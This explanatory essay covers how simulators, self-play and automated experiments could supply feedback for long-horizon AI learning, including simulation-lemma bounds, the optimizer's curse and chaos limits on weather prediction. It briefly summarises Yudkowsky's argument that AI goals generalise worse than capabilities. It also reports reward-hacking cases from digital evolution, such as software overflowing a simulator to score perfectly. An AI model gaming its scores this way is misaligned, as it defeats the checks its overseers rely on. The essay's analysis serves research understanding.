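# Manufacturing feedback through simulation, self-play and automated experimentation

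## Why feedback matters and how it might be manufactured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward that scores the results, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to scored outcome, such as a game of chess. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, between an action and the outcomes that matter.

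If an episode lasts T steps and step t gives reward r_t, training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected total r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T. In chess every reward is zero except the last, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The only feedback on an opening move is therefore the final result, which also depends on every other move, so the agent needs many games to learn whether the opening move was good. DeepMind's AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, because a computer can play and score one in moments. Within hours it played chess better than any human. Companies, election campaigns and peace negotiations offer no such supply of practice. Whether simulators or robotic laboratories could provide it affects how soon machines might become competent at projects that take months or years.

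### What a year of practice yields

Feedback is information about how well an action or prediction turned out, used to improve the next one. It can be dense or sparse, meaning that it comes often or rarely relative to the number of decisions. It can arrive immediately or after a long delay. The errors that produce it can be harmless or very damaging. Sometimes nobody can judge the outcome, even afterwards. It helps to consider these four properties separately, because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

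A task such as repairing a small fault in a program that comes with its own tests might take five minutes and end in an automatic score. One machine working round the clock would complete 105,120 such tasks in a year, while a one-year business plan would yield one outcome in that time.

The gap matters more when success depends partly on luck. Suppose a new method raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a learner needs about 1,560 attempts with each method to tell them apart. Those attempts would take eleven days on one machine for the five-minute task and about 3,100 company-years for the business plan.

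A very rich experimenter could found 3,100 companies at once and have the answer in twelve months. This would solve the problem of infrequent feedback but not the delay, because a learner who wants ten rounds of revision, each building on the last, would still wait ten years. Nearly half of the companies would also fail, harming real employees and creditors.

The business plan at least ends in a profit or a loss, but many tasks have no such definite outcome. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares two jobs in a law office. Sorting requests by area of law has clear correct answers, so it is easy to build a verifier, a procedure that scores outcomes automatically. Preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A machine could draft 105,120 filings a year and learn very little if nothing scored them reliably.

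### Yudkowsky's argument, and where it might fail

Much of the interest in this problem comes from an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made in 2022. He holds that the capabilities a machine gains in training will spread to new situations much more readily than any alignment, meaning goals that match what its makers intended.

He begins with AlphaZero, which surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, without studying human games. He sees no reason why human skill should be a ceiling in other fields. He also does not think a shortage of evidence would hold back a much smarter system for long. In theory, one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over competing hypotheses. But in the ideal case, twenty yes-or-no observations are enough to single out one hypothesis from a million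 equally likely ones.

A second step concerns tasks that nobody can practise. Yudkowsky's usual example is building nanotechnology, where a million failed training runs would cost far too much. A machine that succeeds at such a task must have learned its skill from other tasks that were cheap to practise. So he reasons that if very powerful systems arrive at all, their abilities will generalize far beyond their training.

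The third step explains why goals would not generalise as well as capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes the central passage from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which argues that when a system holds a false belief, its predictions fail, and training can use the failure to correct both the belief and the faulty reasoning behind it. Questions about the world have roughly one set of right answers, and every failed prediction pushes the system towards it. Goals get no comparable correction, because many different goals produce the same good behaviour on the test cases, and no observation reveals which ones would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky's precedent is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, but the people it produced became able to reach the Moon and also invented contraception, which works against that spread.

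The argument assumes that feedback from the world corrects false beliefs quickly enough to be useful. This is plainly true in physics and programming, but much less certain in strategy, politics and management. When a party loses an election, its factions explain the loss in several incompatible ways, and each explanation survives until the next election and often beyond it. A general may fight only one major war in a career. A false belief in such fields can last for decades because few observations count decisively against it, which is similar to why Yudkowsky expects a bad goal to last. If feedback is this uneven, capabilities would generalize far in some fields and stall in others.

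Yudkowsky answers that the machinery for working things out is general. His colleague Nate Soares, whom Byrnes also quotes, points out that people landed on the Moon with brains shaped for other purposes, without generations of selection for rocket engineering. That is a fair point about physics, but rocket engineers could put an engine on a test stand and see whether it burst. Nobody can test a theory of why a government fell that way. Whether general skill carries over into such fields is a factual question that the Moon landing does not settle.

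Manufactured feedback could remove the doubt. If a machine could run through thousands of simulated elections or company-years, and the simulations were accurate, it would discover its false beliefs about politics and business as quickly as its false beliefs about chess. That would restore the argument's force in those fields, but only for the half about capabilities. A simulator computes what follows from an action. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result, and running more episodes won't correct a badly chosen score.

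### Three ways to manufacture feedback

One approach is to replace the real system with a simulator, a program that computes what would follow from an action. A simulator that a machine learns from data, rather than one written by programmers, is called a world model. If a simulator could run through a company's year in five minutes, it would produce 105,120 outcomes in a year instead of the one in the earlier example, with little delay and without bankrupting a real company. The usefulness of those outcomes depends on the simulator's accuracy. An agent may score well by relying on the simulator's errors, which is called model exploitation, and a policy may perform worse on the real system than in simulation, which is called the sim-to-real gap.

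Another way to manufacture feedback is to generate the opponent or the task. In self-play, the agent or copies of it supply the opponents or tasks, so the difficulty rises as the agent improves. An automatic curriculum similarly generates tasks that suit the agent's current ability. A simulator alone doesn't provide suitable challenges, and an agent will learn little from an accurate chess program if its only opponent plays badly. Both methods still require a way to determine who won or whether the task was completed.

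The remaining approach is to automate real-world experiments so that more can be run in less time. In a closed-loop laboratory, software picks experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. Because the experiments are real, the results contain no simulator error. Robots can shorten the time between experiments and run many in parallel, but they cannot speed up the process being tested, so a two-year trial of a material's durability still takes two years. The same method works much faster when the experiment is itself a computer program.

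These methods address the rarity, delay and cost of feedback, but none of them creates a standard of success where people lack one. For the legal filing, someone must first build a stand-in for the judge, and the training will only be as good as that stand-in.

### The dispute over a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt how much manufactured feedback can achieve. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which both improved through a feedback loop. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which gave their developers better data for improving them further. AlphaZero's improvement took hours, but the cars' took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the outside world limits the speed of innovation where errors have serious consequences and simulation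 is difficult.

They also describe obstacles unrelated to crashes. Organizations rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so the feedback loop may have to run separately in each industry, or even each firm, and privacy rules restrict sharing what each one learns. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy. They think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

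Field trials also turn up failures that no one had thought to simulate. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, mentions driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more serious case from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-records company Epic, looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test data therefore contained the answer, and this easily obtained feedback did not show whether the tool could detect sepsis before a doctor did.

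The fullest rebuttal is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that a teenager can learn to drive within months by practising occasionally, and that some drive tolerably after as little as ten hours behind the wheel. Any speed limit on learning is therefore high, and self-driving cars have been slow to develop because current machines use data inefficiently. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to assume that this inefficiency will last, or that human efficiency is the maximum. It treats social knowledge as another skill, and asks how efficient a system would have to be to learn something from the few hundred million conversations that people were then having with ChatGPT each day.

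In the driving example, ten hours suffice because so much transfers from the learner's sixteen years of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Whether a machine can get equivalent experience from simulations is the point in dispute. The conversations are frequent, but a chat about a business plan normally ends long before the plan succeeds or fails, so the outcome is missing from the data unless the user returns to report it.

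A bolder reply is that these frictions slow current systems but would not slow a machine as capable as the best human scientists. Such a machine would choose its hypotheses carefully and so learn a lot from a few experiments. It would pick up a firm's unwritten habits as a talented new employee does, by watching colleagues and asking them questions, without a custom-made training environment. Thousands of copies could work in different places and share what each had learned. All this may well be true of such a machine, but the argument assumes that it can already learn quickly from scarce feedback. That bears on how fast the system would spread once built, but leaves open whether developers can build it without the slow loops that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

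Byrnes suggests where that ability might come from. He distinguishes judging an idea by new external evidence from judging it by internal discernment, which means considering whether it is plausible, elegant, and consistent with itself and with what one already knows. Natural selection uses only external evidence, while mathematicians worked for centuries by discernment alone, without the software that now checks formal proofs. Byrnes remarks that a group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics.

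On this view, it is a mistake to judge a machine's prospects by the number of experiments it runs. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because discernment is needed to choose which measurements are worth making and to draw lessons from them. The history of science gives him some support, since some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. He also answers a cynic who claims that the fields without external checks, such as macroeconomics, military strategy and moral philosophy, are the ones that have made no progress in fifty years. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but that it is much too strong.

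The cynic may deserve a little more credit. Byrnes maintains that discernment can improve without any external check. That seems right for mathematicians, but his best evidence comes from mathematics, where such improvement should be easiest. A bad idea in mathematics tends to produce a contradiction that someone can find on paper, whereas a wrong theory of how to run a company can be perfectly consistent. If Byrnes is right more generally, long-horizon competence needs much less manufactured feedback than the figure of 105,120 implies.

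In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed with Narayanan what would settle their disagreement. Cotra emphasized transfer between tasks. She suggested that AI companies might train a system on games, code, other simulated tasks and work inside the companies themselves until it needed little practice on anything else. As an illustration, she said that after ten million repetitions on video games, a system might learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 examples of long real-world work instead of ten million. That thousandfold reduction would make it feasible to train an AI lawyer, since 10,000 cases exist. It would help less with year-long business plans, because 10,000 examples would still require 10,000 company-years.

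The two also disagree about reliability. Narayanan sees a gap between what systems can do and what they can do dependably, and he thinks much of the learning needed to close it has to happen in deployment. He also thinks that how soon a tool becomes useful depends a good deal on how much harm its errors do. A tool that writes research reports is useful sooner than one that spends its user's money, because a poor paragraph does little harm. Cotra suspects that the gap exists because systems lack one or two skills, chiefly noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If machines acquired those skills, nobody would have to make them reliable separately for each application.

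Narayanan said that substantial generalization from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. He would be most persuaded by a real-world ability that developers had produced wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping would also impress him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Cotra pointed out a problem with all such tests. To show that a skill has transferred, outsiders must know that the system did not practise it in training, and they do not have that information.

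## What theory says about planning with an inaccurate simulator

Any simulator of a company will be wrong somewhere, and a small error may or may not matter by the end of a year. Theory gives an exact answer for a simplified kind of system, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Each step also gives a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). That number is also how many steps ahead the agent effectively looks, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The value of a policy is its average discounted total reward.

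### The simulation lemma

Suppose a simulator has the rewards right but the probabilities slightly wrong. The usual measure of the error is total variation, the share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next states. If a customer really buys half the time and the simulator makes it 51%, the error is 0.01. The simulation lemma is that if this error is at most ε for every state and action, the simulator misjudges the value of any policy by at most

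γε / (1 − γ)²

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that both grow with the horizon. A wrong transition can lose at most the value of all remaining steps, which is up to 1/(1 − γ), and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps in which one can occur. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10, or 9% of the maximum value. At γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100. A simulator with a 1% error per step therefore has a useful guarantee over ten steps and almost none over a hundred.

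Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version, which limits the error in each transition probability separately. They saw the result as good news because the accuracy an agent needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. But when the goal is a high average reward, the number of visits they require before a state counts as known grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon requires sixteen times as many visits.

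The common form of the lemma also overstates the worst case. It adds a new error at every step, even after the simulation has diverged from the real system, so the total can exceed 100% of the maximum value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much probability the simulator and the real system still share, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. The exact worst case, as a fraction of the maximum value, is then γε/(1 − γ + γε). For ε = 0.01, this is 8.3% at γ = 0.9 and 49.7% at γ = 0.99.

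The proof includes a pair of systems that reach this limit. In business terms, a firm earns the full reward every day but also faces a 1% daily chance of permanent ruin, which the simulator omits. The simulator is almost perfect on any given day, yet the real firm has a 63% chance of failing within 100 days. To guarantee an error below 10% over an effective horizon of 365 daily steps, the simulator's daily error would have to stay below about 0.03%.

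Lobel and Parr also show that an agent can lose up to twice these amounts if it finds the best policy in the simulator and then uses it in reality, because the simulator may underrate the policy that is best in reality and overrate the one the agent picks.

### Why searching for the best plan makes matters worse

The lemma applies equally to every policy, including one chosen at random. But training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest score, so it tends to select a policy whose score is too high.

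If a simulator scores 100 equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, each plan's score is unbiased. But the highest of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the top-scoring plan will on average fall short of its score by that much. With a million plans, the average shortfall is about 4.9 standard deviations. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers choose the project with the highest estimated value and then find that it falls short, even though the estimates were unbiased.

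The effect weakens when some options are clearly better than others. With three equal alternatives, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which fixed a fault in their simulation that had made the curse look much milder.

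If all the plans are equally good, scoring errors can make the planner overestimate the plan it chooses, but they can't lead it to a worse one. Errors do more harm when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one sound plan has a value of 1 and is scored without error, while 100 worthless plans have scores with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will almost certainly choose a worthless plan. A wider search makes this worse because it includes more unfamiliar plans, and a learned simulator is least accurate where it had little training data.

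Model exploitation is the optimizer's curse inside a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve programs or virtual creatures by repeatedly copying and varying the highest scorers. Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures in a simulator that was inaccurate at high speeds. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and shot them through the water. Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The software soon got nearly perfect scores by applying forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero.

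William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy formula did not forbid. They patched the formula, but the search then produced a result that broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

A badly chosen score can cause failures that look like the result of an inaccurate simulator. Sims also rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would learn to walk, but some grew tall and fell over. The simulated physics was fine, and a perfect simulator would have produced the same result.

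Lehman and colleagues chose their stories as highlights from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often exploitation happens. They also point out that exploitation helps researchers find and fix bugs, but this works only if someone notices that something is wrong. That is easy when a block twitches instead of swimming. It would be harder in a simulated company whose customers never left after a price rise, because the resulting plan would look like a bold pricing strategy.

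More recent experiments with learned world models show the same pattern. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a test in a simulated maze that compared each plan's predicted result with the result of executing it from exactly the same starting state. Further optimization mostly improved the model's scores for the plans, while the executed outcomes stalled. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports that searching more widely helps a planner when the model's errors are small, but mostly lowers the predicted cost when they are large.

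*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) proves that if the errors may be as widely spread as the scores, no method of selecting plans by score guarantees an improvement over picking at random from the same proposals, because every difference between the scores could then be error.

### Remedies and their costs

The lemma suggests simulating only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) built model-based policy optimization (MBPO) on this idea in *When to Trust Your Model*. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it reaches. It trains a model on that experience, picks stored states at random, and runs its policy from each one for k simulated steps. It then trains the policy on these short runs, or rollouts, and goes back to the real environment for more data.

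A larger k lets the agent see where its current policy leads, rather than the older policies that gathered the data, but longer rollouts also accumulate more model error. Janner and colleagues derived a worst-case guarantee in which the best value of k was zero, meaning the agent should not use the model at all. They then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the data. It grew more slowly than in the worst case, particularly with plenty of data. When they put a measured rate into the guarantee, short rollouts became worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

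Short rollouts worked very well in practice. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO took 300,000 steps to match the performance that a leading method without a model reached in 3 million. On a hopping task, rollouts of a single step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns.

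The "real" environment in these tests was a physics program, so they measured errors in the learned model rather than errors in the physics. Short rollouts also limit planning for long projects, because each one has to start from a state the agent has actually reached, and a learned estimate has to stand in for everything after it ends. A company simulator used this way could simulate a week at a time, but only from situations that real companies had been in, and predicting how those situations turn out a year later would require another source of knowledge.

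Another remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. MBPO picks a member at random for each prediction, so a policy cannot easily exploit one model's mistake. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes a planner that scores every plan by its average result across several sampled models. Engineers who write simulators by hand get a similar effect by randomly varying the physical settings, a technique called domain randomization. Ensembles multiply the computation required, and they cannot reveal a mistake that all the members share. For example, models trained on data with no recessions may all fail to predict one.

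A planner can also mark down scores that it has reason to distrust. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation. If true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², a score s becomes

μ + (s − μ) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the errors vary as much as the true values, this halves each score's distance from the mean. If all the scores are equally unreliable, the ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, the less reliable scores are pulled back furthest, which is the correction required in the example of one sound plan among 100 worthless ones. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cruder version that takes the lowest of several value estimates. It reports consistent gains over the best existing methods and concludes that overestimation matters more than long-range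 prediction error, which is usually blamed.

Pessimism makes a planner miss opportunities. A planner that penalizes everything unfamiliar will rarely propose anything new, so it is of little use to an entrepreneur who already knows that the safest plan is the one everybody has tried.

Only new real data can correct the simulator's errors. Kearns and Singh show how to collect it efficiently by dividing states into known ones, which the agent has visited often enough to model accurately, and unknown ones. They prove that either some policy that stays mostly among the known states is nearly as good as the best possible, or some policy has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown state. The agent can use its partial model to find whichever policy exists, so it either does well or learns something. But it learns by visiting unknown states, some of which are ruinous in business or war.

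A poor simulator can still reduce the amount of real data an agent needs. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves this for a class of systems with a simple underlying structure. The agent uses the simulator to learn how to explore, not to choose its final policy. This can cut the number of real trials exponentially, even where a policy taken straight from the simulator fails.

### When the bound is too gloomy

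The simulation lemma describes the worst case, and many simulator errors do no harm. If a simulator overstates next year's sales by the same amount under every plan, it still ranks the plans correctly. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) applies this idea in a test of whether to trust a model for planning. The test first subtracts the error shared by all available actions. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that improvements in planning were more closely related to a decision-based measure than to prediction error, although its tasks were short and the planners already succeeded at nearly all of them.

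A second kind of error is harmless because it doesn't affect value. Lecture notes by Jamieson at the University of Washington state the lemma as an equation instead of a limit. The simulator's error enters only through (P − P̂)V, where P and P̂ are the real and simulated transition probabilities and V is the value of each state. If the simulator sends the agent to the wrong state, but that state is worth exactly as much as the right one, this term is zero. A model can therefore be value-equivalent, giving the correct value for each policy under consideration, while getting most other details wrong. But value depends on the goal, so a company model built to predict profit may be useless once the owners start to care about layoffs.

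The lemma also compares a real system with a simulation that receives no new observations, whereas many controllers observe the system as they act. The planner in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* carries out only the first action of its best plan, observes the result, and plans again. Each observation removes the error the simulator has accumulated, much as a driver who judges distance poorly can still stay in lane by watching the road.

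This works if observations arrive promptly and mistakes are reversible. The worst case in Lobel and Parr's proof has a state that the system can never leave, so further observations don't help once the system enters it. A modestly accurate simulator may therefore be good enough for running a shop, which can correct a bad price next week, but dangerous for choosing where to put a factory, because the manufacturer can't undo a bad choice once the factory is built. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially between observations, so the controller has to observe more often.

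### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot avoid these problems by learning directly from experience without a model. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions, and it need not have a separate component for prediction. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

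The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. Its probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must see the full state. Given all this, anyone who can observe what the agent does for each goal can work out the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

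In their proof, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first move shows which one is easier to achieve. This is similar to learning a coin's bias by offering bets to a gambler who knows it. Someone can repeatedly ask him whether he would rather bet on few heads or many, moving the line between the two each time, and work out the bias from the point where he switches sides.

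For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points at n = 100 subgoals. Reducing that bound to one point takes about 5,600 subgoals. Agents that succeed at longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate models. A second theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the next state need not contain a model at all.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a disaster has a probability of 0.1% per step, the same formula at n = 100 allows an error of almost half a percentage point, nearly five times that probability. An agent could meet every condition of the theorem without learning that the disaster is possible, and in the example of the failing firm, a small daily chance of ruin was what mattered.

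Real agents will also fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the models recovered from them still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer sequences. The requirement to see the full state may also matter less, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view.

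These results don't establish where an accurate model must come from. The agents in the experiment learned theirs from samples of the environment itself, but in principle an agent could also get one from a good simulator, from written records or from watching people work. The theorem concerns the environment in which the agent succeeds, so an agent that masters every goal inside a simulated economy must contain an accurate model of that simulated economy, including the simulator's mistakes.

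Richens and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit. They argue that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning on the job, only as fast as the world responds. This is compatible with Cotra's hope that practice on games could prepare a system to learn law from 10,000 real cases. The system would have to learn from the games how to build a model from few examples, because the facts about courts and clients would still have to come from the cases.

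## What theory says about chaos and the limits of prediction

The simulation lemma covers small errors in a simulator's rules, but a simulator with perfect rules can still forecast badly if it starts from a slightly wrong estimate of the current state. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially until they are no more alike than two states picked at random.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of that separation. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, the distance between them after time t is about

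δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. If λ is positive, errors grow, doubling every (ln 2)/λ. If it is negative, they die away. Now let Δ be the error that ruins the forecast. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

T is the predictability horizon, the time after which small uncertainties have grown so much that a detailed forecast is no better than a guess from averages. Because T grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, long forecasts require far more accurate measurements. If errors double every day, measuring the present ten times more accurately adds 3.3 days. Adding 6.6 days takes a hundredfold improvement, and adding 33 days takes a ten-billionfold one.

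### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified pinball machine. The ball bounces without friction among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, which stand at least L = 5 cm apart. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d, the ball hits the curved disk at a point where the surface's angle differs by at least d/R from the expected one. Reflection doubles this error, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. When the ball reaches the next disk, its position is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is five times the original error.

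So λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of 5¹² in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of one could miss it completely. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a million times the size of an atom, still gives about three.

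Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position to within less than an atom's width, because the ball's velocity would then become too uncertain. This overstates the quantum limit. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows errors roughly ten million times smaller than an atom, although the vibrating atoms of the ball and disks would spoil the prediction well before errors became that small. The correction barely weakens his argument, because a ten-millionfold improvement in precision raises the limit only from 12 bounces to about 22.

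### Lorenz's two results

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) studied a system of three equations for a fluid heated from below. He found that when such a system stays within bounds but never settles into a repeating cycle, slightly different starting states can ordinarily develop into considerably different ones. The weather never quite repeats itself, so it too must be unstable. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but gives no rate, and Lorenz (1982) noted that most estimates of the rate came from running a numerical model several times from similar starting states.

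With a single fixed λ, there is also no absolute limit on prediction, because the horizon keeps growing, however slowly, as the initial error shrinks. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed a stricter limit for fluids like the atmosphere, where gusts, thunderstorms and continent-sized waves interact. It suggested that such a fluid may obey deterministic laws and still be indistinguishable, to any observer, from one that doesn't.

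*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) sets out the two conditions. Errors at small scales must spread to larger ones, and they must double faster the smaller the scale. A sum shows why this makes the horizon finite. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, and that each step below takes 63% as long as the one above it. (That is the ratio for each halving of size in the kind of turbulence Lorenz emphasized.) An error that starts among the smallest eddies then needs

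5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … days

to reach the top, and the total can never exceed 13.5 days, no matter how many steps there are. The five largest steps already take up 90% of it. A network of instruments that tracked every smaller eddy perfectly would add at most 1.3 days. If the steps did not get shorter, the sum would have no upper limit, and better instruments would always buy more time.

The real atmosphere may not meet these conditions. Critics objected that Lorenz had combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution from another kind of flow, and Rotunno and Snyder generalized his model partly to address this. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues from two-dimensional equations that a large number of interacting motions can make the large-scale flow more predictable. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulated winter storms and concluded that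 large-scale errors may often limit forecasts, without any errors cascading up from the smallest scales.

### How far ahead the weather is predictable

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. The paper also collects more recent estimates. One group calculated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent individual storms, errors level off after about 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error and keeps a little skill until about day 23.

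Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, tested directly whether the limit is finite. They ran a conventional physics-based model many times, with starting errors ranging from today's typical size down to a thousandth of it. At first the horizon lengthened steadily as the errors shrank, as the formula for a single λ predicts. But below about a tenth of today's errors, smaller errors grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. That figure depends on their cut-off, the point where the variance of the winds across repeated runs reached a quarter of its eventual level. In a finer simulation that started with tiny errors, the same variance grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mainly in areas of heavy rain.

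### What learned weather models add

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on roughly forty years of reconstructed weather have matched or beaten physics-based models on many measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computation. They are probably the most successful world models of any large natural system. But they behave strangely when tested for chaos. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, found that very small differences in starting conditions grew only slowly in one such model, Pangu-Weather.

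In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig extended the test to six learned models. Some showed no rapid early error growth, and anyone relying on them would conclude that forecasts could reach indefinitely far ahead. Others did show it, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. The growth had no connection with rainfall, and in two models it vanished when they ran the same program on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

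More recent models do a little better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors shifted towards larger scales over five days, as they should. The evidence that the models reproduce rapid error growth at small scales is weaker. At wavelengths of about 400 km, one model started with far too little uncertainty and stayed too low, while the other three started with so much that there was no room for growth. The evidence is also limited to forecasts that began on a single day in June 2021.

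In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate learned weather models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Leaving out the fast motions cut the Lyapunov exponent of the slow ones to about an eighth of its true value. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that learned weather models also succeed because they pick up the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions cause.

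Their evidence from a real weather model is harder to interpret. Pangu-Weather comes in versions with time steps ranging from 24 hours down to one. With shorter steps, errors grew more like those in a physics-based model, and useful forecasts shortened from 9.3 days to 2.0. But the one-hour version also has to feed its output back in 24 times a day, so ordinary accumulated error could explain much of the loss. That version also produced more small-scale variation than is physically possible.

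Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from learned models, that the atmosphere may be more predictable than theory holds. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they used an optimizer to adjust the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as normal measurement errors, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

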